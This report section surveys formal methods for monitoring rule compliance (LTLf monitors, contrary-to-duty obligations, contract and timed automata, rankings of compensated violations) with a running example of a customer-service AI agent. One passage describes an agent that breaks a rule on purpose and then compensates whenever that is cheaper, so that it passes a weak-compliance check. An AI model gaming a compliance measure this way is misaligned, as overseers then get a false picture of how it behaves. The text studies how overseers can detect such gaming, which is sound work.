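A monitor can also give a verdict after every step, and it reports a violation as soon as no continuation of the run could avoid one. According to Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, this works for every LTLf formula, but not for every formula about infinite traces. The monitor doesn't need a model of the agent, so it suits systems whose internal workings are inaccessible or too complex to formalise. Winkler and colleagues include robots, business processes and AI agents among these systems.

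### The operators

LTLf is *linear temporal logic* interpreted over finite traces. The original logic assumes a trace never ends, which makes sense for an operating system but not for an agent that finishes its task. A formula combines facts such as "read" using the usual connectives (¬, ∧, ∨, →) and a few operators that refer to later steps.

| Operator | True at a step if |
|---|---|
| X *p* ("next") | there is a next step and *p* is true there |
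| WX *p* ("weak next") | *p* is true at the next step, or there is no next step |
| F *p* ("eventually") | *p* is true at this step or a later one |
| G *p* ("always") | *p* is true at this step and every later one |
| *p* U *q* ("until") | *q* is true at this step or a later one, and *p* is true at every step before that |

X and WX differ only at the end of a trace. If the agent reads a file at the last recorded step, there is no next step, so "X notify" is false and "WX notify" is true. By choosing one operator, whoever writes the norm decides, perhaps without noticing, whether a duty left unfinished at the end of the record counts against the agent.

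### An automaton for Norm 1

The whole of Norm 1 fits into one formula, which we can call *Repair*:

*Repair*: G((read ∧ ¬ticket) → (X notify ∨ XX notify ∨ XXX suspend))

In words, whenever the agent reads without a ticket, it sends a notice at one of the next two steps or suspends itself at the third.

An automaton is always in one of a fixed number of modes. Textbooks call these "states", but this report uses "modes" to avoid confusion with the states of a trace. Each new state of the trace moves the automaton to another mode or leaves it in the same one. Some modes are *accepting*, and the formula is true of a trace if the automaton is in an accepting mode when the trace ends.

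The automaton for *Repair* has to keep track of how long ago the agent read without a ticket and whether it has responded. Five modes are enough as long as the agent doesn't read again while a response is due:

- *Clear* is the starting mode and the only accepting one. An unauthorised reading leads to *two steps left*, and anything else leads back to *clear*.
- From *two steps left*, a notice leads to *clear* and anything else to *one step left*.
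- From *one step left*, a notice leads to *clear* and anything else to *suspension due*.
- From *suspension due*, suspension leads to *clear* and anything else to *failed*.
- Nothing leads out of *failed*.

The table gives the automaton's mode after each step.

| Run | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | clear | clear | clear | clear | clear | clear |
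| B | clear | two steps left | one step left | clear | clear | clear |
| C | clear | two steps left | one step left | suspension due | clear | clear |

All three runs end in *clear*, so *Repair* is true of each.

If the agent reads at two or three steps in a row, several responses may be due at once. The automaton then needs a mode for every combination of the three waiting modes, for a total of nine. The number of modes grows quickly with the deadline. If the agent had ten steps for its notice instead of two, the smallest automaton of this kind would have 2,049 modes.

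Run F also ends in *clear*, because a single notice covers every reading in the last two steps. *Repair* therefore favours the agent by allowing one notice for two readings. This would be a serious fault with several customers, because the fact "notify" doesn't record whom the agent notified, and a notice to one customer would also cover an unauthorised reading of another's file. *A Framework for the Systematic Comparison and Evaluation of Compliance Monitoring Approaches*, by Ly, Maggi and colleagues, lists ten functions that compliance monitors typically need, drawn from the literature and five case studies. One is to track separate instances of the same rule, so that if a client closes two orders and the warehouse delivers only one, the monitor reports one instance as satisfied and the other as violated.

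### Recording that run B broke a duty

*Repair* is true of run B as well as run A, because a notice is simply one of the ways to make the formula true. To record the unauthorised reading in run B, the monitor needs a separate formula for the primary duty:

*Ticket*: G(read → ticket)

Two further formulas complete the set. *Notice* is *Repair* without the option of suspension, and *Log* expresses Norm 2:

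*Notice*: G((read ∧ ¬ticket) → (X notify ∨ XX notify))

*Log*: G(read → log)

| Formula | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ticket* | true | false | false | false |
| *Notice* | true | true | false | true |
| *Repair* | true | true | true | true |
| *Log* | true | true | true | false |

Any run that satisfies *Ticket* also satisfies *Notice* and *Repair*, because it contains no unauthorised reading. The three formulas therefore form a scale from strict to lenient. Combined with *Log*, they reproduce every verdict that Governatori's method gave on these four runs. *Ticket* and *Log* together match strong compliance, *Repair* and *Log* match weak compliance, and *Notice* and *Log* match the stricter variant of weak compliance.

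Nothing in the formulas marks *Ticket* as the duty and *Repair* as the fallback, so somebody still had to know which was which. People disagree about whether such formulas express a norm at all or only sort runs correctly.

### Four verdicts

While a run is in progress, the verdicts "true" and "false" are not enough. After step 3 of run B, for example, the agent hasn't sent its notice but still can. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore use four verdicts that are standard in runtime verification.

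| Verdict | Meaning | Mode of the automaton |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently true | true now, and no continuation can make it false | accepting, and so is every mode reachable from it |
| Temporarily true | true now, but some continuation makes it false | accepting, but some reachable mode is not |
| Temporarily false | false now, but some continuation makes it true | not accepting, but some reachable mode is |
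| Permanently false | false now, and no continuation can make it true | not accepting, and neither is any reachable mode |

A program can work out the verdict for each mode in advance, so the monitor only has to look it up. For *Repair*, *clear* means temporarily true, *failed* means permanently false, and the waiting modes mean temporarily false. *Repair* is never permanently true, because the agent could always read another file. This holds even after the agent suspends itself in run C, since the formula does not encode the fact that a suspended agent cannot read files.

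*Ticket*, by contrast, is temporarily true until the first unauthorised reading and permanently false from then on, because nothing later can undo the reading. An overseer watching run B sees *Ticket* become permanently false at step 2, while *Repair* is temporarily false at steps 2 and 3 and true again at step 4. Run E is harder to judge because its record stops while *Repair* is temporarily false.

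De Giacomo and colleagues also list the verdicts possible for each standard pattern of DECLARE, a language for describing business processes by their constraints. The verdict on "whenever *a* happens, *b* must happen eventually" is always either temporarily true or temporarily false. Because this pattern sets no deadline, an agent can put off *b* for as long as the run lasts and never receive a final verdict against it.

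A monitor can also combine several formulas into one and detect violations that it would not detect by checking each formula separately. Suppose that during a fraud investigation the agent must neither send notices nor suspend itself, written G(¬notify ∧ ¬suspend). After an unauthorised reading at step 2, this formula is temporarily true and *Repair* is temporarily false. But no continuation satisfies both, so their conjunction is already permanently false. Separate monitors might not report a permanent failure until step 5.

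### Formulas about other formulas

*Repair* merges the duty and its remedies into one formula. De Giacomo and colleagues keep them separate by using formulas whose conditions are the verdicts on other formulas. An extended version of the work, *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020), describes this kind of compensation as the temporal version of contrary-to-duty obligations.

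LTLf is too weak for this purpose because it cannot always describe the set of traces that could still be extended to satisfy a given LTLf formula. *Linear dynamic logic* over finite traces (LDLf) can describe this set because it adds regular expressions, which are patterns built from sequence, choice and repetition. This does not raise the computational complexity.

To express "φ is permanently false" in LDLf, one takes the automaton for φ and marks as accepting every mode from which an accepting mode is reachable. The altered automaton accepts exactly the traces that could still end up satisfying φ, and a standard procedure converts it into a regular expression. The same steps produce an expression for ¬φ. The formula φ is permanently false if the trace so far matches the expression for ¬φ but not the one for φ.

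The example in the 2014 paper is a purchase order that a customer may not cancel after closing it. A customer who does so anyway has to pay a supplement:

if "no cancelling after closing" is permanently false, then F pay

The requirement to pay covers the whole trace, so a supplement that the customer paid before cancelling also counts. De Giacomo and colleagues find this acceptable here but not always. For other cases, they put a regular expression that matches the part of the trace containing the violation in front of the requirement, so that only later payments count. Taken literally, their expression also matches every longer part of the trace, because a permanent violation stays permanent, so a payment would stop counting as soon as the run continued. They evidently mean the shortest match, which ends with the violation.

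Treating Norm 1 in the same way, by requiring a notice once *Ticket* is permanently false, would cover only the first violation, because *Ticket* fails only once. If an agent reads without a ticket, notifies the customer and then reads again, it has already met the requirement, and the later reading calls for no response. *Repair* handles this case better because its condition is the reading itself, not the verdict on a formula.

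The 2020 version also lets an author make a constraint apply only at steps where another constraint has a certain verdict, or state which of two constraints takes precedence when they conflict. Stating precedence does part of what the superiority relation does in defeasible logic.

### Building an automaton or rewriting the formula

The size of the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so constructing it can take longer than anyone is willing to wait. In September 2026, Winkler and colleagues compared this approach with *progression*, which builds nothing in advance. After each step, the program rewrites the formula into whatever remains for the rest of the run to satisfy. In run B, *Repair* changes as follows:

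- After step 2, what remains is notify ∨ X notify ∨ XX suspend, together with *Repair* itself for any later readings.
- After step 3, it is notify ∨ X suspend, together with *Repair*.
- After step 4, only *Repair* remains.

To find the verdict, the program first tests whether the formula would be true if the trace ended at this step. If so, it checks whether any continuation could make the remainder false. If not, it checks whether any continuation could make the remainder true. The remainder also shows a human reader what the agent still has to do. When the formula joins many rules, progression can report on each one, which is hard to do with a single automaton for the whole formula.

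Winkler and colleagues ran both methods on 8,108 pairs of a formula and a trace, with a limit of 180 seconds per pair. Of these, 4,471 used formulas from a program synthesis competition. The other 3,637 came from the event logs of real business processes, and each of their formulas joined all the constraints a mining tool had found in a log. The two methods never disagreed on a verdict.

On the business logs, the automaton method finished 2,621 pairs (72 per cent) and progression finished 3,535 (97 per cent). Over both sets, progression solved 18 per cent more pairs than the automaton method. When the automaton method failed, it had almost always run out of time while building the automaton. Where both methods finished, the automaton method was about twice as fast. A combined method starts with progression, builds the automaton in the background and switches to it once it is ready. It solved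 about 30 per cent more pairs than the automaton method alone.

Progression sometimes failed to finish when the automaton method did, and in every such case the final verdict was permanent. Winkler and colleagues suspect that proving no suitable continuation exists is harder for their software than finding one. This weakness matters for compliance because a permanently false verdict is the one an overseer most needs.

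They also tested formulas that compare numbers. No method can always give a verdict on such formulas. Progression finished 32 of 36 examples, and the automaton method finished 19.

None of these limits affects a formula as small as *Repair*. A company with hundreds of rules can avoid most of the computational overhead by giving each rule its own automaton, but it then loses the early warning that several rules can no longer be satisfied together.

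### Norms with a trigger, a content and a deadline

Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which many programs act in a shared environment, often use one fixed pattern instead of a whole logic. Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision*, define a *conditional norm* by a trigger, a content and a deadline. Each of the three is a condition that a state either meets or does not. The conditions for a violation are as follows:

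- The agent violates an **obligation** if the trigger holds at some step *i*, the deadline holds at the same or a later step *j*, and the content holds at no step from *i* to *j*.
- The agent violates a **prohibition** if the trigger holds at some step *i*, the content holds at the same or a later step *j*, and the deadline holds at no step strictly between them.

For the duty to notify, the trigger is "read without a ticket" and the content is "notify". The deadline must be a recorded fact, not a number of steps, so whoever arranges the record must add a fact such as "timeout" at the second step after the reading. Run B then satisfies the duty, because the notice arrives at the same step as the timeout, and run C violates it. If the record never contains a timeout, the agent cannot violate the duty however long it waits.

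The extra fact is needed because conditional norms cannot express how many steps have passed. Dell'Anna and colleagues point out that no conditional norm can distinguish the trace *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃ from *s*₁, *s*₁, *s*₂, *s*₃. An LTLf formula can distinguish them using the operator X.

Small details of the definition can also change a verdict. Suppose we encode the ban on reading as a prohibition that begins at any step without a ticket and lasts until a ticket opens. If a ticket opens at step 2 and the agent reads the file at the same step, the definition counts a violation because no step lies strictly between the trigger at step 1 and the reading, even though the agent had a ticket when it read the file.

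The pattern does not include a remedy. In this line of research, the system punishes a violation with a sanction such as a fine, and the duty to suspend would have to be a separate norm triggered by the missed notice.

In return, the pattern is simple enough to check in time proportional to the length of the trace and to learn from data. For example, a road authority that wants to prevent collisions can collect records of traffic with and without them, then look for a norm, such as a speed limit, that drivers violated in every record with a collision and in none of the others. Forbidding collisions directly would not be sensible, because no driver fully controls whether one happens. Dell'Anna and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a norm exists is NP-complete, so every known method may take exponential time in the worst case.

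### Contract languages

LTLf has no operator for the relation between a duty and its remedy, so a formula has to express it using other operators. Contract languages make it a basic operator. Pace and Schneider, in *Challenges in the Specification of Full Contracts*, write CTD(α, *C*) for an obligation to do α with a second contract, *C*, that takes effect if the party fails to do it. A similar operator covers prohibitions. CTD(α, *C*) differs from a choice between α and *C* because the party cannot satisfy *C* until it has violated the obligation.

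The exact time of a violation therefore matters, and Pace and Schneider use a story to show how hard it can be to determine. A law requires people to hand in Form A on Monday and Form B on Tuesday, unless officials stop them. John spends Monday on the beach, and the police arrest him as Tuesday begins. The police argue that he broke the law by not handing in Form A. His lawyer replies that the duty covered both forms and that officials prevented John from fulfilling it. To avoid such disputes, Pace and Schneider propose that a contract fails as soon as nobody can satisfy it any longer, which is also when a monitor's verdict becomes permanently false. Under this rule, John's violation occurred on Monday.

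In the contract language CL, the remedy appears as a subscript of the obligation or prohibition. Leaving the ticket aside, Norm 1 could look like this, with F now meaning "forbidden":

F_C(read), where *C* = O_D(notify + 1.notify) and *D* = O_⊥(suspend)

The plus sign means a choice, the dot means a sequence, and 1 means a step at which anything may happen, so *C* requires a notice at one of two steps. This is a reparation chain in different notation, and ⊥ marks its end as before.

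### Contract automata

*Contract Automata* (Azzopardi, Pace and colleagues, 2016) turns contracts into a different kind of automaton from the one for *Repair*. Each mode specifies the norms in force while the automaton is in it, and the parties' actions move the automaton from one mode to another. In one example, a bank permits John to make transfers whenever he is logged in to his account. After a malicious login attempt, the automaton enters a mode that forbids both logging in and transfers until the bank resolves the matter.

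Because a contract binds two parties, permissions have a different meaning here. Only the other party can violate an agent's permission. For example, if John is permitted to make a transfer but the bank gives him no way to do so, the bank is in breach.

When the contract includes reparations, the automaton marks every transition, for each party, as satisfied, violated, or violated with a reparation to follow. One automaton can therefore distinguish run A from run B, which in LTLf requires both *Ticket* and *Repair*. It marks the reading at step 2 as satisfied in run A and as violated with a reparation to follow in run B.

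When several norms are in force at once, the simplest version of these automata does not identify which of them a party violated. Suppose a passenger may take hand luggage and a coat on board. If the crew refuses the luggage, it must send it as cargo, and if it refuses the coat, the passenger may report this. Either way the next action is boarding the plane, so the action alone does not determine the remedy. *Extended* reparation automata solve this by labelling each transition with the norms a party has violated.

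In a *hierarchical* reparation automaton, a single mode contains a whole contract and a second contract that takes over if a party breaks the first. For example, after cancelling a flight, an airline must book a hotel room for the passenger. If it doesn't, it must provide a hotel voucher or, failing that, pay compensation. Whichever of these it does, the passenger must then hand in the hotel receipt. The nesting shows where the reparation ends and the ordinary contract resumes, which a flat automaton does not. But hierarchical automata again provide no way to determine which of several norms a party violated.

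### Adding clocks

So far every deadline has been a number of steps or a recorded fact, but real rules often refer to hours or months. In one of Ly and colleagues' examples, a passenger ship that leaves Amsterdam must moor in Newcastle within 16 hours. Making every step a second long would work poorly, because the automaton for *Repair* roughly doubles in size with each step added to the deadline.

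Timed languages use clocks instead. *Sound Conflict Analysis for Timed Contract Automata* (Azzopardi and Pace, 2024) describes automata in which every event has a timestamp, transitions can reset clocks, and each norm has a condition on the clocks. A party violates a prohibition if it performs the action while the condition holds. It violates an obligation if it has not performed the action by the time the condition can no longer hold.

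A norm in such an automaton is either *ephemeral*, lapsing when the automaton leaves the mode the norm belongs to, or *persistent*, staying in force afterwards. For the customer-service agent, the permission to read while a ticket is open would be ephemeral, and the duty to notify would be persistent.

Azzopardi and Pace leave out timeouts for brevity, so their automaton checks the norms only when an event occurs. If an agent read a file without a ticket and then did nothing, this version would not detect the missed notice until somebody acted again.

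Their main subject is conflict between norms. Suppose a person must release a resource within 15 minutes of a request but must not release it halfway through a high-priority transaction. The two rules conflict if a request arrives during such a transaction. Azzopardi and Pace count this as a conflict even when the person could still release the resource in time after the transaction ends. Persistent norms make conflicts hard to find because a conflicting norm can come from a mode that the automaton left long ago. The proposed algorithm converts persistent norms into ephemeral ones, and this conversion can be exponential in the number of norms.

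Several other timed languages, including Themulus and a timed version of the two-place "ought", have an operator for reparation. Their designers have not agreed on definitions. *On the Specification and Monitoring of Timed Normative Systems* (Azzopardi, Pace and colleagues, 2021) lists duration, conflicts, attempted actions and the discharge of duties among the choices a designer has to make.

One such choice is how to define "conform." C-O Diagrams are a graphical contract language whose semantics are defined by networks of timed automata. In *Conformance Verification of Normative Specifications using C-O Diagrams* (2012), an implementation conforms to a contract if it satisfies every obligation and prohibition or, after a violation, carries out the corresponding reparation. By that definition, the agent in run B conforms as fully as the agent in run A.

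## Does a compensated violation count as compliance?

Many people would refuse to rate run B as highly as run A, because the agent in run B read a file it had no right to read, and a notice two steps later did not undo that. Others would pass the run because, after reading the file, the agent did exactly what Norm 1 requires, and some would give it a mark in between. They all agree on the facts but disagree about whether a verdict of compliance should mean that the agent never broke a rule, has nothing left to put right, or behaved better than it might have.

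### The case for failing run B

A repair at step 4 does not undo a violation at step 2. In the usual semantics, everyone in an acceptable world meets their obligations. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) points out that a contrary-to-duty obligation arises only in a world that already falls short of this, and that fulfilling it does not make the world acceptable. In *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, Mellema and Dignum (2022) prove something similar for a temporal logic they designed for simulated societies. Their logic records the time of each violation, so if an agent violated a norm at time 2, that stays true for the rest of the run, and a later repair adds a second fact without removing the first.

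The violation may also affect how other rules apply. Governatori's *Thou Shalt is not You Will* contains an invented privacy act that forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but gives a defence to a collector who destroys the information before looking at it. The act also forbids collecting medical information unless the collector has permission to collect personal information. In the example, a company without a court order collects both kinds of information, then destroys the personal information without looking at it.

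The company compensated for its first violation by destroying the data. But it never had permission to collect personal information, so the ban on collecting medical information applied, and it broke that ban too. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, who agreed without hesitation that collecting the medical information was illegal. He calls this survey "pseudo empirical". Still, to conclude that the collection was legal, one would have to treat destroying the data later as equivalent to having had permission to collect it.

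### The case for passing it

Governatori nevertheless holds that a process is still compliant if it compensates for all its violations. In his work on Regorous, he argues that obligations differ from other constraints because a process can continue after violating one, and that contracts typically include clauses on what a party owes after breaching another clause. *Semi-automated checking for regulatory compliance in e-Health* adopts the same principle.

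The best reason to agree with him is that a strict checker doesn't distinguish agents that respond to their mistakes from agents that don't. Suppose the agent reads without a ticket and then neither notifies the customer nor suspends itself. Under strong compliance, that run and run B both fail, and nothing in Norm 1 after the first sentence affects either verdict, though whoever wrote the rest of the norm presumably meant it to matter. A company that handles thousands of cases also needs to know which still require action, and strong compliance doesn't separate those from the ones its staff have already put right.

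How convincing it is to count a compensated violation as compliance depends on the remedy. Governatori says that a compensation can either specify a less ideal alternative or impose a penalty. Paying an invoice late with interest is a less ideal alternative, and the creditor still receives everything she was owed, plus the interest. His example of a penalty is a deed under which contributors to a project give warranties and must reimburse the project's foundation for any loss if they breach one. A contributor's payment makes up the foundation's loss but doesn't make the warranty true.

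### Duties that only limit the damage

A contrary-to-duty obligation may only tell the wrongdoer how to avoid making matters worse, without requiring compensation. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* distinguishes what Governatori calls *compensatory* obligations from ordinary contrary-to-duty ones, and the two differ formally in what triggers them. The fact ¬*p* alone triggers the ordinary form, ¬*p* → O*q*. A compensatory obligation requires a violation, which means ¬*p* together with an obligation to do *p*. In the privacy act, the ordinary form would oblige a company to destroy information that a court had ordered it to collect.

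This settles when the second duty arises but, as Governatori concedes, not whether fulfilling it makes good the violation.

Forrester's murderer is the clearest example. Compare two pairs of rules:

- Return the book within three weeks. If you don't, pay a fine.
- Do not murder. If you do, murder gently.

As reparation chains, these become "return ⊗ pay" and "¬murder ⊗ murder gently". A borrower who pays the fine is weakly compliant, and so is Smith, who murders Jones gently. The second result is absurd, but the two chains have the same form, so recognizing the absurdity requires knowing what murder is.

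Real texts are harder to judge. It is unclear whether a prompt recall under Article 20 of the AI Act compensates for selling a system that does not conform. It looks more like damage limitation, since a recall does nothing for people already harmed, but the duty has the same form either way. Lawniczak describes a further complication in the act's rules on notified bodies, the organisations that assess whether high-risk systems conform. If a notified body violates certain obligations, the authority that supervises it acquires a new obligation. Even if the authority fulfils that obligation, the notified body is no less at fault. If a formula omits who has to act, a checker could count one party's action as the other's.

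Even Governatori's own example of a less ideal alternative could just as well be read as two separate duties. A clause in the Australian telecommunications code requires suppliers to resolve complaints fairly and efficiently and to escalate them if the customer asks. He treats the escalation as compensation for violating the first duty, but the customer's request triggers it whether or not the supplier has violated that duty.

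Mellema and Dignum avoid some of this guesswork by giving every norm separate entries for repair and punishment. In their example, a person who drops litter in a plaza repairs the violation by picking it up. A second norm imposes a fine only if the person leaves the plaza without picking it up. Norm 1 could use the same distinction. The notice repairs something, because the customer learns what happened to her file, while suspension is closer to a punishment. Governatori's Comp function records both as compensations.

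### One notice for two readings

Requiring an obligation to be compensable makes run D fail, as it should. Run F shows a second weakness in the definition of "compensated", which this requirement does not fix.

Comp assigns compensations to the *content* of an obligation, so it has an entry for ¬read but none for "the reading at step 2" or "the reading at step 3". In run F, the first reading puts notify into Force for steps 3 and 4, and the second puts it there for steps 4 and 5. Since Force is a set, the two duties appear as a single entry at step 4. The agent sends its one notice at step 4, within both periods, so it does not violate notify. Run F is therefore weakly compliant and also passes the stricter variant. An agent that read the file at every step could comply by sending a notice at every second step.

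The same bookkeeping can also make a run look worse than it was. Suppose an agent reads without a ticket on ten widely separated occasions, sends nine notices in time, and neither sends the tenth nor suspends itself. It has violated notify, so ¬read is uncompensated in the trace as a whole. The run should fail, but the checker cannot report that the agent compensated for nine of the ten readings.

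Mellema and Dignum designed their logic for repeated violations. Earlier systems marked a state as either in violation or not, and had trouble with duties that recur, such as paying rent. In the new logic, a violation counts as repaired when the agent has since made at least as many repairs as there were unrepaired violations at that point, including the one in question. If we date the violations in run F by the readings, the count goes as follows:

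| Reading | Unrepaired violations at that step | Notices since then | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 2 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Step 3 | 2 | 1 | no |

On this count, run F fails, and it would have passed if the agent had sent a second notice at step 5.

Run F should pass as weakly compliant if its notice covered both readings, since a second notice would add nothing. If the notice covered only one, the customer still doesn't know about the other. The recorded fact "notify" doesn't show how many readings the notice covered, so either Norm 1 should require a notice for each reading or the trace should record that number. Until then, counting is the safer default for an overseer, since at worst it requires an unnecessary notice. Either way, run F fails strong compliance, because the agent broke the prohibition twice.

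Counting does not solve every problem with recurring duties. Mellema and Dignum acknowledge that their obligation operator can't handle two deadlines of the same norm at once. With their operator, a tenant has no obligation to pay June's rent until she has paid May's or missed its deadline.

### Fines and fees

A *fee* is the price of doing something permitted, while a *fine* is a penalty for doing something forbidden. If one driver pays 40 euros to use a car park for a day and another pays the same amount for leaving her car on the pavement, only the second has done anything wrong. A reparation chain preserves this difference because it treats paying the fine as a second-best way of satisfying the norm. The verdict "weakly compliant" loses the difference, because a driver who parks on the pavement every day and always pays the fine passes every time.

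An agent that aims only at weak compliance may therefore choose to violate the obligation and compensate whenever that is easier than obeying it. If getting a ticket opened takes the customer-service agent ten minutes and sending a notice takes no time, the fastest policy is to read first and notify afterwards. Every run would then look like run B and pass.

Tummala and Inclezan (2025), in *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance*, built a planner that weighs penalties in this way on purpose, because an agent on a rescue mission may have to break some rules. They tested it on a simulated car in a small street grid. Each traffic rule has a penalty of one to three points, which the agent incurs at every step at which it breaks the rule. On one route, the planner found these two plans:

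| Mode | Rules broken | Penalty points | Time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency | none | 0 | 67 |
| Emergency | one "Do not enter" sign, four speed limits | 15 | 30 |

In emergency mode, the planner minimises time first and uses the points only to choose between equally fast plans, so the agent would accept any number of points to save a single unit of time. The points also stop increasing at 20 miles per hour above the limit, so driving at 85 where the limit is 25 adds the same number of points as driving at 45.

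Tummala and Inclezan let the agent break some rules in exchange for penalty points, but not those that protect pedestrians and children near school buses. For these, they propose a much higher penalty, such as 50 points, and a constraint that rejects any plan that would incur it. In one emergency scenario, the car drives at 85 miles per hour to a crossing, stops for the pedestrians and then continues. An earlier planner, whose emergency mode compared plans only by their number of steps, drove through without stopping. Tummala (2023), in *Penalization Framework For Autonomous Agents Using Answer Set Programming*, also raised the possibility of automatically disabling an agent after it reaches a maximum number of points.

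A single trace does not show whether the agent in run B made a mistake or decided that the file was worth a notice, since both would leave the same record. Many runs may show which it was. If the agent reads without a ticket once in a thousand runs, it probably made an error, but if it does so in half of them, it has probably found that notices are little trouble. An overseer should therefore count all violations, including those the agent has compensated for.

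Other rules that depend on a permission can show whether a text imposes a fine or a fee. If destroying the data were a fee for collecting personal information, the company in the privacy act example would have had permission to collect that information, and could therefore also have collected the medical information lawfully. The lawyers' answer implies that they did not read the act this way.

### Whether the broken duty persists

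After a violation, the original duty may remain in force beside the duty to make amends, whereas someone who has paid a fee owes nothing more. This leads to a puzzle that Prakken and Sergot identified, known as the *pragmatic oddity*. If you make a promise, you ought to keep it, and if you don't keep it, you ought to apologise. If you break the promise and both duties are then in force, you ought to keep it and also apologise for not having kept it.

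Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo (2021), in *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, see nothing odd in having both obligations at once. In their view, the trouble comes from combining them by the *aggregation* principle of many deontic logics:

(O*p* ∧ O*q*) → O(*p* ∧ *q*)

Aggregation turns the two duties into a single obligation to keep the promise and apologise for breaking it, which nobody can fulfil. Run B contains a similar case at step 2, where ¬read and log are both in force. Aggregating them would oblige the agent not to read the file and to log that it had read it.

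The simplest solution is to give up aggregation, but then two unrelated duties, such as logging a reading and encrypting the log, no longer yield a duty to do both. Most earlier work sorts obligations into classes and does not combine obligations from different classes. Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo follow a suggestion by Parent and van der Torre and combine two obligations only if neither depends on a violation of the other. Their logic constructs an explicit derivation for each obligation, so a program can check this condition without much extra computation. In run B, the duty to log depends on the agent having read the file, which violates ¬read, so the two obligations do not combine.

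For the customer-service agent, this restriction may be too cautious. At step 3, the agent ought not to read the file again and ought to notify the customer about the first reading. The agent can fulfil both duties, but the restriction would prevent us from combining them because the second depends on a violation of the first. The dates already prevent the conflict here, as they did for helping on Friday and apologising on Saturday.

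None of this affects the verdicts on the six runs, because Governatori's checker compares single obligations with single facts and never combines them. It would affect an agent that combined all its obligations into one goal and tried to plan for it.

The definition of weak compliance has a problem with perdurant obligations, which remain in force after their deadline. Suppose the company has a perdurant obligation to acknowledge a complaint, and must also credit the customer's account if the acknowledgement is late. If it pays the credit but never acknowledges the complaint, it has compensated for the violation, because Comp(acknowledge) contains only the credit. The run is therefore weakly compliant, even though the company still owes the acknowledgement.

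Adding "acknowledge" to its own set of compensations does not help, because the company would then have compensated for missing the deadline only if it had compensated for missing the deadline. Whoever writes the rules has to make the late acknowledgement a separately named obligation and list it beside the credit.

### Ranking the runs

A checker can use more categories than pass and fail. Lam, Hashmi and Kumar (2020), in *Towards a Formal Framework for Partial Compliance of Business Processes*, call an execution with compensated violations "partially-compliant", which puts run B in a separate category. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* gives a logical reason for having more than two levels. Complying with a contrary-to-duty obligation leads to a situation that is imperfect but better than ignoring it, and a semantics that only separates ideal from non-ideal worlds cannot express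 this ranking.

Severity, as well as compensation, can make one run better than another. Gasparini, Norman and colleagues, in *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*, treat the severity of a violation as separate from whether a remedy exists. In their example, a patrol boat, a drone and a helicopter guard a restricted area at sea. One of them must intercept any intruder. If none does, one of them must send a report. The drone must also keep its location secret, which it can't do while intercepting. The people in charge may well consider an unreported intruder worse than revealing the drone's location, although neither rule is a remedy for the other.

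Gasparini and colleagues let whoever writes the norms state such judgements as a *partial order*, which ranks some pairs of norms by severity and leaves others unranked. They prefer this to adding up penalties. They ask whether a murder, which typically earns 25 years in prison, is equivalent to 50 robberies, which typically earn six months each. Tummala and Inclezan's first scale has the same problem. It gives three points for failing to stop for pedestrians and one point for driving slightly too fast, so three minor speeding violations add up to the same penalty as one failure to stop. Tummala and Inclezan use the 50 points and the absolute constraint to avoid this.

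From the order over norms, Gasparini and colleagues derive an order over possible worlds. World *w* is preferable to world *w*′ if

- *w*′ violates some norm *N* that *w* complies with, and
- every norm that *w* violates and *w*′ complies with is less severe than *N*.

A world has rank 1 if no other world is preferable to it. Every other world ranks one place below the lowest-ranked world that is preferable to it.

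The method compares states rather than runs, but we can apply it to runs A to D by treating each run as a single state. That state violates a norm if the agent violated the norm at any step. The table gives the runs' ranks under three assumptions about severity.

| Run | Obligations violated | No severities stated | Missing log entry worse than missing notice | Missing notice worse than missing log entry |
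|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | ¬read | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | ¬read, notify | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | ¬read, log | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Run A ranks first and run B second however severe each violation is, because the violations in run B are a subset of those in runs C and D. This is a good argument for ranking, since it places run B below run A, as critics of weak compliance want, but above runs C and D, in which the agent did something worse.

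The order of runs C and D depends on whether a missing notice is worse than a missing log entry. If it is, run D correctly ranks above run C, even though only run C is weakly compliant. In run D, the customer at least knows that the agent read her file. Run D fails weak compliance because Norm 2 includes no remedy for a missing entry, and a norm's author can omit a remedy for reasons that have little to do with how serious the violation is.

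The ranking considers only whether the agent violated a norm, not how often, so if one notice is enough for both readings, run F ties with run B. Penalty points separate the two runs, since the agent incurs them again for the second reading. But Tummala and Inclezan's framework has no way to remove penalty points for a repair. A notice could only save the agent the further points for failing to notify.

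A ranking also doesn't tell an overseer when to intervene, so somebody still has to choose a threshold. Gasparini and colleagues base theirs on severity. For instance, they use a model checker to determine whether the guards can always intercept or report an intruder without violating any norm of a given severity. Such a threshold depends on how much harm a violation does, which may suit an overseer better than one that depends on whether the norm's author specified a remedy.

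### Other meanings of "weak compliance"

Several authors use "weakly compliant" in a sense unrelated to compensation, for a business process with at least one possible trace that complies. A process that allows both run A and run D is weakly compliant in this sense, even if every actual case turns out like run D. According to *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation* (2020), one can verify the contrasting property, *full* compliance, by checking whether any trace of the process violates an obligation.

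In work on policies for agents, "weak compliance" can refer to gaps in the rules. Tummala, following a 2008 definition by Gelfond and Lobo, calls an action strongly compliant if the policy permits it, and weakly compliant if the policy does not give enough information to decide. If a delivery drone's policy covers only flying height and landing places, then playing a tune on arrival is weakly compliant. Weak compliance applies only to permissions and prohibitions, because an agent either complies with an obligation or doesn't. Tummala and Inclezan later call weakly compliant actions "underspecified", which is much clearer.

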